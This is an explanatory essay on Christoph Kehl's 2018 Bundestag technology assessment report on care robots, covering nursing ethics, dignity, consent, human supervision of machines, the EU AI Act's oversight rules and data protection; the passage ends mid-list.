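# Christoph Kehl on autonomy, dignity and human oversight in AI-driven care

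## Kehl, the Bundestag's technology assessment office and the 2018 report

Christoph Kehl is a researcher at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), a scientific body that advises the German parliament on the consequences of new technology. His main work on care is the report *Robotik und assistive Neurotechnologien in der Pflege* (2018) ("Robotics and assistive neurotechnologies in care"), which parliament printed. In *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik* (2018), a chapter in Oliver Bendel's book *Pflegeroboter*, Kehl writes in his own name about how to develop care robots responsibly and the ambivalent role of ethics in the process. Both texts concern which parts of care a machine can take on and which have to stay with people, a question that grew more pressing in Germany as the population aged.

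Kehl studied environmental sciences at ETH Zürich and philosophy at the Free University of Berlin, then took a doctorate in science and technology studies, the field that examines how research and society shape one another. He has worked at TAB since 2012. An undated staff page, ITAS's *tab team*, lists him as a research associate under Armin Grunwald, the head of the office. (ITAS is the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe, which runs TAB.)

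Care robots are one of many subjects Kehl has written about. His publication list at TAB runs from biodiversity and digital farming to forests and recycled materials. The item closest to AI is a 2020 study of autonomous weapon systems, written with Reinhard Grünwald. In September 2025 he and six colleagues published a foresight report on the health system. The list has no title on care robots after May 2018, so his views on them concern the machines of that time. The list gives no basis for attributing to him an opinion on, for example, chatbots in nursing homes.

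### The office and its method

Technology assessment means studying the likely effects of a technology on society while there is still time to steer it. The Bundestag set up its technology assessment office, TAB, in 1990. It kept TAB outside its own administration by giving a fixed-term contract to the department that later became ITAS, then part of the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre. According to *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, a chapter in the Bundestag's documentation, this arrangement was meant to tie TAB closely to existing scientific work in Germany.

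The Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment decides what TAB works on, and other committees can propose topics. The education committee and the Committee on the Digital Agenda jointly proposed the care project. A standing group of members of parliament, one from each parliamentary group, follows the studies. TAB's *Robotik in der Pflege* (2018), a four-page summary of Kehl's findings, lists that year's members, who came from six parliamentary groups, from the Left to the AfD.

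That arrangement probably explains why a TAB report ends in options for action. TAB's client is the whole parliament, so a study that took one party's side would be of little use to the other five, and the decision belongs to the members anyway. In their preface to the 2018 report, the committee chair and the rapporteurs say it provides information for parliament's own deliberations. Kehl describes the job as giving orientation in a field where hopes and fears exceed what is known. In 2018 he could not tell whether robots would ever spread widely in care, so he saw no urgent need for new rules on their use, only a need to think the rules through before they arrived.

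Kehl words the options in the conditional. A right of veto for people in care "would be" an obvious option, and regular inspections of robots, modelled on the German roadworthiness test for cars, would be a more far-reaching one. He still takes positions. He calls it an important political task to ensure that care providers do not use the time robots save to cut staff, and he criticises the government's research policy. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research wanted to make Germany a leading supplier of care technology, and Kehl writes that this gives reason to fear that ageing is viewed as a mainly technical problem.

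### From the 2016 report to the 2018 report

The 2018 report is the second half of a larger project on what TAB called *Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung*, roughly the blurring of the line between human and machine. In the first half, which ended in late 2015, Kehl and Christopher Coenen surveyed neurotechnology and autonomous robotics. Neurotechnology couples electronic devices to the brain or nervous system and so makes people more technical. Autonomous robotics produces machines that act more independently and come to resemble people. Kehl and Coenen also assessed how realistic the visions attached to both fields were, including artificial intelligence at or above the human level and the technical enhancement of human nature.

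Their report appeared in 2016. According to Kehl's summary in the 2018 report, it concluded that neither an AI takeover nor a re-engineered human being was to be expected in the foreseeable future, and that the political importance of these developments probably lay less in such scenarios than in less spectacular questions with more bearing on everyday life and ethics. That judgement was based on the technology of 2015.

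The 2016 conclusion that the everyday questions were the important ones led Kehl to choose the care of old people as the next subject, because those questions were pressing there. Machines had long been part of care, he notes, but it was now realistic to hand over work on a person's body to a machine that acts on its own. The choice also let TAB deal with the research committee's separate request for a study of robots in care.

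According to TAB's English project page, *Robotics and assistive neurotechnologies in the care sector*, Kehl managed the project from 2016 to 2018. He started by asking how robots can contribute to good care, what ethical problems automation brings, whether the existing rules on safety, liability and data privacy are adequate, and how to govern development so that the results meet real demand and find acceptance. Neurotechnology stayed in the title but was reduced to a short digression in the text. Only one kind of care robot, the mobility aid, could then be combined in any sensible way with a device that reads brain signals from outside the skull.

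### The commissioned opinions and Kehl's own voice

TAB commissioned three outside opinions for the 2018 report, and Kehl states that substantial parts of his text are based on them.

- Manfred Hülsken-Giesler and Hartmut Remmers, of the university of philosophy and theology in Vallendar, wrote on the potential and limits of autonomous assistance systems from the standpoint of nursing science.
- Birgit Graf and Karin Röhricht, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, wrote the engineering opinion, a case study of how developers build robots for nursing homes.
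- Philipp Richter, of Kassel, wrote on the legal questions that autonomous care robots raise.

VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, one of TAB's partner organisations, added two surveys of technological trends. The report thus draws on work by several contributors. Kehl takes responsibility for selecting, arranging and condensing their material, for combining it with other sources, and for his own research and analysis. He does not claim that every judgement in the report is his own.

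The German text subtly marks where Kehl is paraphrasing an expert. Such passages open with the words *dazu und zum Folgenden* ("on this and what follows") and the expert's name, and the paraphrase often runs for several paragraphs. The chapter conclusions and the closing chapter are more his own, but they also include expert judgements. For example, his closing summary says that nobody should reject robots close to the body, or welcome robots at a distance from it, on principle, because each case needs its own professional assessment. This is one of the report's most quotable positions, but Kehl cites Hülsken-Giesler and Remmers for it, so he is best described as adopting their view.

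The distinction matters most with the engineers. Graf and Röhricht's institute has been developing Care-O-bot, a household assistant robot, since the late 1990s, so they were assessing a field in which their own employer builds machines. They advise that continuous state funding is very important for such projects, and Kehl attributes this advice to them. His own recommendation is more reserved. He writes that the funding needs a clearer strategy and "not necessarily an expansion". Kehl also acknowledges that Graf read his manuscript before publication. This is a reason to keep the engineers' funding advice separate from Kehl's, but it doesn't discredit the engineering opinion, which explains a good deal about why development is slow.

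Kehl's chapter in Bendel's book is the most reliable source for his own views. In it, he writes that the prospect of widespread robot use in care causes great moral unease, "and rightly so". In the report, he tends instead to record that people have such fears and that the evidence is limited.

### What counts as a care robot

The 2018 report takes its definition of "robot" from a 2016 report by the government's Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation: a powered machine that has a certain degree of autonomy, acts physically within a particular environment and carries out the tasks intended for it. Autonomy here means the technical ability to carry out actions within a given space without direct control, not a person's freedom to set their own goals. Because a robot must act physically, the definition excludes the sensor networks that many German homes for the elderly then expected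 to install, which can detect a fall but cannot help the person up.

A care robot is a machine of this kind that acts physically or socially in the care of old, ill or disabled people. Kehl excludes surgical robots, rehabilitation robots, prostheses and household robots such as vacuum cleaners, though he admits that the boundaries are not sharp. He sorts the rest by purpose into three groups.

Robots for physical assistance help with everyday tasks, either by supporting the person in need of care or by relieving staff. The simplest example is the feeding aid, which pushes food onto a spoon and brings it close to the user's mouth. This makes a large difference to a disabled person who cannot eat alone.

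Social robots provide emotional support or company, or connect people with each other. For these robots, communication matters far more than gripping or lifting. The best-known example is Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, which care homes use mainly in therapy for people with dementia.

Mobility aids help people who have difficulty walking or grasping. They include exoskeletons, which are robots that the user wears on the body. The grouping is rough, because an exoskeleton can help an old man walk but can also help the nurse who has to lift him.

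Kehl says the scheme is only a rough guide. It still shows how little most of these devices resemble the humanoid robots in films, which can take over all of a nurse's work. By 2018 only a handful of products, nearly all simple and specialised, had reached everyday care.

### The demographic case

Politicians became interested in these machines because of a set of forecasts. German care insurance, compulsory since 1995, covers only part of the cost of care and pays current benefits out of current contributions. Having more old people and fewer workers therefore raises its spending and lowers its income. Its spending had already risen from about 5 billion euros in 1995 to 29 billion in 2015, partly because parliament had extended the benefits.

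According to the 2018 report, around 2 million people in Germany needed care in 1997 and 2.9 million in 2015. The report gives forecasts of about 3.5 million for 2030 and about 4.6 million for 2050. These numbers come from a study for the health insurer Barmer GEK, which assumed that the share of people needing care in each age group would stay roughly the same, so the projected increase results from the ageing of the population.

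The Federal Statistical Office counted almost 5.7 million people in need of care at the end of 2023, already over a million more than the forecast for 2050. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the forecast predates a 2017 reform that widened the legal definition of needing care, chiefly to give people with dementia easier access to benefits. Kehl knew of the reform and cites an official expectation that it would add 200,000 people in its first year alone, but he kept the older projection, so if anything he understated the pressure he described.

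The second half of the case is staff. At the end of 2016 there were 36 job-seeking geriatric nurses for every 100 vacancies in Germany, down from 39 two years earlier. The shortage was one of trained nurses, as there was no comparable gap among assistants with little training. How far it would grow was anyone's guess:

| Forecast in the 2018 report | Year | Missing staff |
|---|---|---|
| Afentakis and Maier (2010) | 2025 | 193,000 trained nurses |
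| Barmer GEK care report (2016) | 2030 | 352,000 full-time posts |
| Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (2017) | 2035 | about 270,000 people in nursing and health occupations together |

The rows cover different groups of people as well as different dates, so they can't show a trend. Kehl sensibly concludes that the direction is clear but the size is not. He adds that such projections assume politicians will do nothing, but in 2017 Germany already had a minimum wage for care workers above the general one, and parliament had just passed a reform of nurses' training. Better pay and working conditions, immigration and new forms of housing could all change the numbers, which is one reason he rejects the argument that staff shortages make robots unavoidable.

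Kehl thinks that robots have a place in care when they take over errands and heavy lifting or help people do more for themselves, but that they should not replace human attention. In his view, developers should start from the needs of people in care and their carers rather than from what is technically feasible, and the public should decide what role it wants robots to have before they arrive in large numbers.

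## Nursing theory and ethics on replacing or supporting caregivers

Kehl's view that robots should not replace human attention rests on a theory of good care. In the 2018 Bundestag report, he takes this theory from Manfred Hülsken-Giesler and Hartmut Remmers, the nursing scientists TAB commissioned. He sets it out before he turns to ethics because he thinks nobody can judge what a robot adds to care, or takes away from it, without a clear idea of what care is.

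Hülsken-Giesler and Remmers argue that a good nurse combines general knowledge, such as how to prevent pressure sores, with an understanding of the particular patient, which Hülsken-Giesler calls "access to the other". The nurse has to find out how this patient experiences an illness, what matters to him and what he wants, and then check whether the general rule holds in his case. Much of this information comes through the senses, from sounds, smells, movements and facial expressions, and it changes from day to day. Kehl concludes in his chapter that care and the machines meant to support it can be standardised only in part. The machines have to fit the situation, because nobody can expect frail or confused people to adapt to a device.

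Kehl also cites health research to show that human contact matters. Berkman and Syme found in 1979 that people without social ties were more likely to die early, and later studies linked having little social contact to mental decline in old age. These findings are correlations, and poor health can also isolate people, so they support the theory but don't prove it.

### The care process

The way nurses organise their work pulls in the other direction. Since the 1980s, with encouragement from the World Health Organization, the profession has adopted a model called the care process. It divides care into at least four steps:

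1. Assess: collect information and judge what care the person needs.
2. Plan: set goals and choose measures.
3. Carry out the measures.
4. Evaluate their effects, which leads back to a new assessment.

German nurses mostly use a six-step version from 1981, built on the same idea. The model helped establish nursing as a profession and also made care easy to automate. Once care consists of separate steps with defined goals, software can record each one. Nurses wanted such systems as support, and managers wanted the data for administration and cost control. A computer or, in principle, a robot can then take over individual steps.

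The model's weakness is that it sets out a procedure without saying what care is for, and German care homes rarely add a theory of their own that does. As a result, according to a 2004 study by Bartholomeyczik and Morgenstern that Kehl cites, nurses' systematic records concentrate on physical problems, which are easy to define and measure, and largely leave out the patient's social and emotional life and own point of view.

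Earlier waves of technology had similar effects. According to 1999 research that Kehl cites, patients in intensive care can become "invisible" because nurses focus on the machines and the data. Electronic patient records seem to have a similar but weaker effect. But there is also some evidence that technology raises the profession's standing, and nurses in one German study felt that electronic documentation had strengthened their professional self-image.

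### A test for robots

Hülsken-Giesler and Remmers reject the rule of giving practical tasks to robots and emotional ones to people, because most tasks are both. Helping someone from the bed into a wheelchair has an emotional side, and so does feeding a person with severe dementia. Many developers work on these tasks, partly because care institutions already treat them as purely mechanical. If robots take them over on that basis, the emotional side may disappear altogether.

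The two nursing scientists therefore propose a test that looks at what a robot does to the core processes of care, meaning the parts that depend on a relationship between two people. They consider a robot justified if it

- supplies information that helps nurses decide what to do, or
- frees time for the core processes, for instance by taking over deliveries.

They consider it questionable if it

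- obstructs the core processes, for instance by leaving fewer occasions for contact,
- distorts them by pushing attention and feeling to the margins, or
- prevents them altogether by replacing the caregiver.

Kehl adopts the test in his conclusion to the chapter and adds that a robot can also create room for the core processes by making old people more independent.

A transport robot passes most easily, since Hülsken-Giesler and Remmers use logistics as their example of a justified use. Kehl is slightly more cautious and finds the automation of logistics less worrying than other uses, though "not entirely unproblematic". Applying the test suggests one reason for his caution. A nurse who brings a glass of water also looks in on the resident, so a robot that brings the water saves the nurse a walk but deprives the resident of a visit. This loss doesn't arise when a robot moves laundry along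 a corridor.

*Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026), a notice from the German science news service idw, describes a robot that the MuRoC project is building for logistics in care settings and that can also interact with patients. The transport function would meet the 2018 criteria, but the interaction would need a separate check of whether nurses end up talking to patients less.

Kehl counts lifting among the strenuous routine jobs in which robots can undoubtedly relieve staff, but the nursing scientists use getting someone out of bed as their example of a task with an emotional side. Together, these points suggest that a lifting aid is acceptable if a nurse operates it at the bedside, since it spares her back and she can pay more attention to the person she is lifting. The aid would replace a moment of care if the home left the resident alone with it.

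Kehl also judges companion robots by how they are used. He writes that Paro, the robot seal, would be ethically questionable as a mere substitute for company, but can also serve as a therapeutic aid that gets carer and patient to interact. The carer matters because Paro runs through fixed patterns of behaviour and cannot respond to what a particular patient feels, while people with dementia can still experience and express emotions late in the illness.

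The test therefore can't approve or reject a product without considering how it is used. The same robot seal can pass in one care home and fail in another, and a buyer can't predict the result from the data sheet. Kehl accepts this and asks for studies of how each use changes the way people in care homes deal with one another.

### Whether freed time stays in care

The case for robots rests mostly on the hope that they will save staff time. Kehl thinks this is desirable in the long run only if care providers do not widely use the savings to cut staff, and he isn't confident that they will refrain. Many homes are under financial pressure and robots are expensive, so a home that buys one has a reason to recover the money by spending less on wages.

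He also describes how this could get worse over time. With fewer staff, residents become more isolated, and isolated people seem to need more technical monitoring, which again replaces human visits. Kehl also cites an opposing view from Hielscher and colleagues, who studied technology in German care for the elderly in 2015. They doubted that productivity gains would be large enough to allow further staff cuts, because the homes were already so short of staff. Kehl leaves the question open. Measuring the effects on workload would answer part of it, but even if the technology saved a lot of work, managers would still decide how to use the time.

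The public was less undecided. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pflege* (2019), the transcript of a German Ethics Council conference, opens with a survey by the engineering academy acatech and the Körber Foundation. Of the respondents, 80.8 percent expected robots to reduce the human attention that people in care receive, and almost 53 percent feared that only the wealthy would be able to afford human care in future. Hardly anyone had encountered a care robot at the time, so these expectations are evidence of distrust rather than harm.

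Staffing law could encourage the cuts or prevent them. Philipp Richter, TAB's legal expert, looked at the rules in the state of Hesse, where a care home must employ enough suitable staff for the work. A robot cannot count as a full employee under this rule, because it cannot provide the social side of care and, for reasons of human dignity, may not provide it alone. But if a home separated mechanical from social work more strictly than homes do now, robots could help it meet the required staff number for the mechanical tasks, and it would need fewer people for them.

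Richter's reading has a hopeful side, since the remaining nurses could turn to conversation and company. Kehl criticizes separating these from physical tasks because it could gradually push human contact out of care. His objection seems right on the theory he has adopted. If lifting and feeding are also moments of attention, a home that makes them purely mechanical has already lost part of its care, even before it uses any robots.

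### The 2017 definition of care need

Care insurance is a second way in which human help could be reduced. Until the end of 2016, assessors measured need mainly by estimating how many minutes an untrained helper would take to assist someone with washing, eating, moving about and housekeeping. They then assigned one of three levels. This served people with dementia badly, since many are physically able to wash or eat but cannot organise these tasks.

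Since the 2017 reform, care needs have been assessed by how independent people are rather than by how many minutes of care they need. Assessors give points in six areas, including mobility, mental abilities, self-care and social life, and use the result to assign one of five grades. Under the official guidelines, people are independent if they can carry out an activity without another person's help, even if they use an aid.

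A woman who cannot bring a spoon to her mouth without a device depends on someone to feed her, and this raises her score. If a robotic feeding aid lets her manage meals, she counts as independent in that activity, and her need for care in the legal sense is smaller. If the change moves her into a lower grade, she is entitled to less support, although her arms are no stronger than before. She may well prefer eating by herself, but she has also lost a claim to the company that came with being fed.

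In 2015, the ethicist Arne Manzeschke feared that the new definition could become a strong incentive to put technical solutions before human ones, since a low degree of need also keeps the costs of care insurance low. Kehl adds that insurers might then grant some kinds of help only after a person has exhausted every technical option.

In 2018 this was still only a possibility. Care insurance pays only for aids on an official list, and manufacturers have to prove benefit, safety and quality to get a product onto it. The lists then consisted mostly of familiar aids such as hearing aids, electric wheelchairs and adjustable beds. Almost all of the few newer systems were on the health insurers' list, so patients needed a specific diagnosis to get one. Manzeschke's argument is therefore mainly about what the rule permits, not how insurers have used it.

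Several safeguards bear on these risks, and some of them were already part of German law or policy:

- **Staffing minimums.** The coalition agreement of 2013 promised minimum staffing standards in care, and state laws such as the one in Hesse already contained general requirements. They protect human contact only as long as authorities count people and not machines.
- **Quality assurance.** The nursing reform of 2017 reserves three tasks for trained nurses: determining what care someone needs, organising the care process, and evaluating and securing its quality. The carrying out of measures is not on the list, so machines could take on more of it while a nurse still judges the result. But if that judgement relies on the usual records, it may miss a loss of attention.
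- **No systematic preference for technical help.** This is Kehl's own position. He writes that such a preference would be anything but socially just, because some people cannot handle the technology or are afraid of it. He suggests that they should be able to choose human help instead, an idea related to the right of veto.

Kehl also argues that care insurance would have to pay a large part of the cost of robots, without reducing the human care on offer, if robots are not to widen the gap between rich and poor. He admits that the hoped-for savings could then hardly be achieved. This makes his safeguards harder to accept for governments that turned to robots partly to save money.

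### Robots as the unavoidable answer

Some advocates skip these questions by arguing that there will be no choice. Kehl gives the example of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which predicted in a 2013 policy paper that robots would successfully counter the care shortage and become indispensable to everyday care within a few years. Such advocates usually cite Japan, which has funded care robots for longer than Germany.

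Kehl objects that the argument hides the political alternatives he raises when discussing the staffing forecasts. How much professional care a society needs also depends on who in a family takes on care. He also objects that the argument relies on a simplistic and partly visionary picture of robots, when their actual contribution was still unclear.

Kehl adds in his chapter that the belief that robots are inevitable has consequences. Germany had redefined care need and was funding robot research, which both made later use of robots more likely. Researchers on individual projects discussed how to use the machines, but nobody had organised a wider public debate on whether to use them. Decisions like these can make robots look unavoidable later, even if they were avoidable at the start.

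Alexander König, a robotics professor at the Technical University of Munich, has since made the shortage argument more cautiously. In an August 2026 interview with n-tv, *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht*, he says that the choice in future may be between robots and no care at all. The nursing scientists' test assumes that the alternative to a robot is a person. If König is right, that assumption may not hold. Where no person would have come, a robot that washes or feeds someone does not prevent any human care, and refusing it in the name of human contact would be hard to justify.

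But König qualifies his argument with "perhaps", and his own timetable weakens it. He does not expect the big breakthrough before 2036, so capable robots would come too late for the shortage of the next ten years. Germany will have to deal with that shortage by other means, and how well it does so will largely decide whether it ever faces the choice König describes. His warning is a good reason to develop the robots, but it does not show that Kehl was wrong to insist on the alternatives.

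### Speculative ethics

Kehl criticises those who fear robots as much as those who promise them. His main example is *In the hands of machines?*, a 2006 article in which the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow "imagine a future aged-care facility where robots reign supreme". There, machines wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who need never speak to any human except fellow residents, relatives and community workers.

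Kehl calls this kind of argument "speculative ethics", a criticism that Alfred Nordmann first made of the ethics of nanotechnology in 2007. Someone making such an argument describes a distant technical future, treats it as inevitable, and then condemns it. Kehl thinks this has little practical use. Nearly all ethicists already reject fully automated care, and most developers say they are aiming for something else. Harder questions get too little attention, such as whether a robot seal deceives a person with dementia. He also thinks the scenarios oversimplify care by looking mainly at isolation, and mislead the public about what robots can do.

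Kehl understands why ethicists write this way. So few care robots were in use that there was little experience to judge. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can steer a technology early on, before they know its effects, but find it hard to steer by the time they do. Kehl wants ethicists to study actual use where they can.

The Sparrows' article is more useful than Kehl's criticism of it suggests. He concedes that extreme scenarios can clarify concepts and draw attention to basic moral problems, and the nursing scientists' test supports this. Its last criterion, that a robot must not replace the caregiver, rules out exactly the kind of care home the Sparrows describe. Their example shows that something can be missing even when every resident is clean, fed and safe. Kehl's report also cites the Sparrows for a more modest and more plausible claim, that relatives may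 feel less responsible once a system monitors an old person's safety.

*Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen* ("Care robots will dehumanise us"; Reinboth, 2026) is an interview in the online magazine Krautreporter with Stephen Milford, a theologian and medical ethicist at the University of Basel. Milford accepts robots that carry samples or clear away dishes, which he regards as ordinary tools, but he objects to using humanoid robots for what he calls the "dirty work" of care, above all cleaning people who are incontinent. Developers in Japan intend their robot AIREC to change nappies, which makes his objection harder to dismiss as speculation.

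Milford thinks that people should learn to help others when they are vulnerable, and to accept being vulnerable themselves. If robots take the ugly part of care and humans keep the pleasant part, he argues, caregivers and patients both lose the chance to learn this. He therefore agrees with Kehl that robots may assist with care but not replace it, but he is stricter about where assistance ends. His argument counts against having a robot clean a patient so that the nurse has time to talk, though many people would consider that a good use of freed time.

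Milford's position is weakest on what to do about people who disagree. He knows that many find it embarrassing when another person cleans them, and Reinboth asks him what entitles him to tell people what they should want. Milford replies that the law also makes people wear seat belts. The comparison is not very convincing, since seat belts prevent measurable injuries, while his conviction comes from his wife nursing him when he was very ill. He admits that this is unscientific. A reader of the magazine told Reinboth that robot support at home, together with visits from human carers, would not be a bad alternative for her.

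## Ethical and legal analysis of autonomy, dignity, data and supervision

Kehl starts from the person's own wishes, whereas Milford would have people accept human help they would rather avoid. In the ethics chapter of the 2018 Bundestag report, Kehl uses four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress formulated for medicine in the 1970s: respect the patient's self-determination, act for the patient's good, avoid harm, and distribute benefits and burdens fairly. He thinks care robots put the most strain on the first two. A robot can help an old woman live as she likes and help keep her safe, but these aims often conflict.

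### Personal and technical autonomy

Engineers and ethicists use "autonomy" in different senses, which Kehl strictly separates. Personal autonomy is the freedom to set one's own values and goals and to decide by them, without others determining the decision. A robot that finds its own way to a resident's room has only technical autonomy, the ability to act without direct control. It has no will of its own, and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions.

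Kehl warns that an uncontrolled increase in machines' autonomy could undermine people's autonomy. The more a machine determines when and how it acts on someone's body, the less that person controls what happens to her, and many people in care are too frail or confused to stop the machine. But more autonomous machines don't always reduce personal autonomy. A wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself gives its user more freedom, as long as she chooses where it goes.

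### Dignity and the ban on treating people as objects

Kehl traces the high rank of personal autonomy to Immanuel Kant, who argued that human beings, as free and rational creatures, can give themselves moral laws. They are therefore ends in themselves, and nobody may use them merely as a means. The word "merely" allows for ordinary dependence. A patient relies on a nurse to get washed, and the nurse relies on the patient for a living, but neither treats the other as a mere tool.

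Kehl finds this idea in Article 1 of the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable, and in several more specific rules. Care insurance law requires care facilities to respect dignity. Informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide over data about oneself, also derives from dignity. Doctors need a patient's consent for every treatment and normally may not override a refusal, even one that harms the patient.

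Kant's account of dignity is difficult to apply to care because it bases dignity on reason, which advanced dementia takes away. The constitution protects the dignity of every human being, whatever their mental abilities, so the legal argument is safer here than the philosophical one.

Richter sets the limit at instrumentalisation, reducing a person to a mere object. A robot would do this if it handled people like things to be managed, for example by washing or feeding them roughly, or by carrying out care against their will.

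### Protection and self-determination

Fall detection shows the conflict in its mildest form. Sensors record how someone moves, and software detects critical changes and calls for help. Research by Remmers and Hülsken-Giesler suggests that this can make old people less anxious, so it may improve their lives even if they never fall. But the system has to monitor them constantly to detect a fall. Kehl treats this as an intrusion into privacy, which people need to live by their own decisions.

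GPS tracking of people with dementia goes further, since its purpose is to monitor their movements permanently. Its defenders say that it protects people and lets them move around more. Critics, among them the Sparrows and the robot ethicists Amanda and Noel Sharkey, argue that it turns people into objects of electronic measurement and control, even when the intentions are good. The two sides may have different uses in mind, since a tracker can increase a man's freedom by allowing him to walk to the park alone or reduce it by alerting staff whenever he reaches the gate.

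With robots, the conflict also becomes physical. Kehl asks whether an assistance robot may help a fallen person up against her will, for her own good. He calls the question difficult and doesn't answer yes or no. In his summary, he says only that the robot would clearly go too far if it degraded her, for instance by handling her carelessly. The ethics chapter is stricter. Richter's examples of degrading treatment there include any care against a person's will, which would rule out helping her up.

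The most sensible rule for a designer is probably that when the woman refuses, the robot should stop and call a nurse, who can find out whether she is injured, confused or simply afraid of the machine. Kehl doesn't propose this rule, but it fits his preference for human control.

### Why consent often fails

If a well-informed person freely agrees to a tracker beforehand, her autonomy remains the standard even though she is agreeing to limit it. But her consent counts only if she understands what she is agreeing to and its consequences. Many people with advanced dementia cannot understand this, and they are also the people who need the most monitoring and physical help. Kehl sees no ethically convincing solution for them yet.

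The law offers a partial answer, since a court-appointed guardian can consent on a person's behalf, but a diagnosis of dementia is not enough for this. Someone has to assess each case, and the result depends on the complexity of the decision as well as the illness. A woman in the early stages might understand what it means for a robot to bring her water, but not what it means for software to analyse her movements for months.

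A guardian's agreement is not enough for restraint either. In 2018, section 1906 of the German Civil Code required a court to approve measures that restrict a resident's freedom, such as a wheelchair with a guard against falling out. Richter concluded that a robot would need the same approval if it held someone upright by gripping them around the body. In January 2023, a reform of guardianship law moved the rule to section 1831, which applies to mechanical devices, medication and any other means of depriving residents of their freedom regularly or for a longer period. The wording is broad enough to cover robots, but a judge's approval doesn't ensure that the resident is treated with respect.

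### What a robot near the body must be able to do

Richter derives several design requirements from the ban on instrumentalisation. They apply to robots that interact closely with people in care and have some technical autonomy. Such a robot must be safe, but safety alone does not guarantee dignified treatment.

- It has to treat people individually instead of running a standard programme. If someone has trouble eating, for example, it must offer the food with particular care.
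- It has to be able to stop or adapt an action that the person does not want.
- It must never wash people or take them to the toilet against their will just because the timetable says so.

These demands are much harder to meet than they sound. To stop when someone is unwilling, a robot must first recognise unwillingness, which a person with dementia may show only by turning away or tensing up. Richter therefore thinks that even robots with purely mechanical tasks need advanced perception and social skills if they work in direct contact with people, unless a human carer steers them.

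Kehl expected simple machines with little autonomy to dominate for many years, so in practice this exception was the only way to use most robots close to the body. The timetable rule is also an indirect criticism of care without robots. Staff who are short of time also wash people on schedule, but a nurse can see that a resident is upset and come back later.

### Supervision by carers

TAB's summary of the report states that the ethical problems become more acute the closer robots come to people who need help and the more autonomous the machines are. Richter and the engineers Graf and Röhricht describe three ways to deal with this:

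1. Keep robots away from the body, where less strict safety rules apply.
2. Allow robots with autonomous functions to work on people only under a carer's supervision.
3. Build robots that can use their sensors to act safely on their own.

Kehl favours the first two. He considers it essential to keep personal care under human control as far as possible, even if the hoped-for savings are lost, because machines that act largely by themselves could treat vulnerable people carelessly. The term "human oversight" for this part of his work comes from later EU law, not from Kehl.

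Kehl's remark about savings is realistic. A nurse who stands next to a lifting robot saves little time, while one who watches five robots on a screen saves more but may not notice that a resident is frightened. Kehl doesn't say how close the supervisor has to be or how many machines one person may supervise, although the value of supervision depends largely on both.

An emergency stop cannot replace a carer either, because a confused resident might press the button while the robot is carrying someone. European machinery rules require robots to have an emergency stop, which limits how autonomous they may be, since people must always be able to stop them.

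The EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from the law firm, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gives businesses more time to comply. The new date depends on the type of system:

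- The rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator explains in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The list includes emotion recognition, so it could cover a companion robot that reads residents' moods.
- For AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a delay of 12 months. This moves the date from August 2027 to August 2028.
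- Machinery is no longer directly subject to the act. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation.

The exception for machinery matters because Kehl expected most care robots to count as ordinary machines rather than medical devices. If he was right, the AI Act's oversight duties will not apply directly to most of them even after 2028. Whether a carer has to be present will then depend on machinery rules and on the care home's general duty to protect its residents.

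### The right to refuse a robot

Richter finds no constitutional right to avoid all care by robots. A resident's general freedom of action must be weighed against the care provider's freedom to run a business, and the balance may differ from case to case. Parliament could oblige providers to offer care entirely without robots, but the constitution does not require it to.

Kehl nevertheless suggests that parliament could give people in care a right of veto for especially sensitive personal care. The two positions are compatible because the constitution sets a minimum and parliament may go beyond it. He admits that a veto would put the wishes of people in care above providers' business interests, but he thinks this is appropriate when robots work close to the body.

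A resident can already refuse to let a robot wash her, since nobody may normally wash her against her will. The veto would also entitle her to have a human do it instead. Without that entitlement, her refusal might leave her unwashed, and few people would call that a free choice.

Kehl's legal model for a veto is weaker than a real veto. It is a provision in disability law that lets people choose between forms of support, but it only covers "justified" wishes. Under care insurance law, providers should similarly meet people's wishes about their care if these are reasonable. A real veto would have to be stronger than either rule, and there would have to be enough staff to provide care when someone refuses the robot. If one nurse is looking after a whole floor at night, a resident who refuses may have to wait a long time.

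### Data protection

A robot that brings people their medication needs data on who they are and what they take. It may also record visitors and staff. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a care home needs either consent or a statutory permission to process such data. Richter recommends relying mainly on statutory permission, because consent is uncertain in care.

Residents must both understand the decision and consent voluntarily, yet they depend on the home that asks for their consent. Under the GDPR, consent is free only if people can refuse without disadvantage. Richter concludes that the home would have to offer an equivalent service that uses little or no personal data, which would usually mean human care. This requirement would therefore give residents much of what Kehl's veto is meant to give them.

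Statutory permission is more reliable for the home but leaves residents with less choice. If the care contract includes care by robots, the home may process the data it needs to fulfil the contract. Health data, such as blood pressure or a dementia diagnosis, need further justification. The GDPR allows their use for health and social care if a professional with a duty of confidentiality is responsible. Richter advises that nurses or doctors should decide what the robot records, for what purpose and for how long, so data protection law also leads to a form of human supervision.

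The GDPR also limits data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, which fits poorly with learning robots that improve by collecting more data than their present task requires. But the care home largely sets the purpose itself, and if it chooses "the best possible care", it can justify recording almost anything. Kehl warns that people then largely give up control of their data, even though better care is in their interest. A robot can also log nurses' movements, and the home has to involve its works council before introducing one.

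Two instruments are meant to bring data protection into the design of robots:

- **Impact assessment.** Before using a technology that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, an operator must describe the data processing, assess the risks and plan countermeasures. Richter expects this to apply to most care robots. An operator that fails to do it risks a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover.
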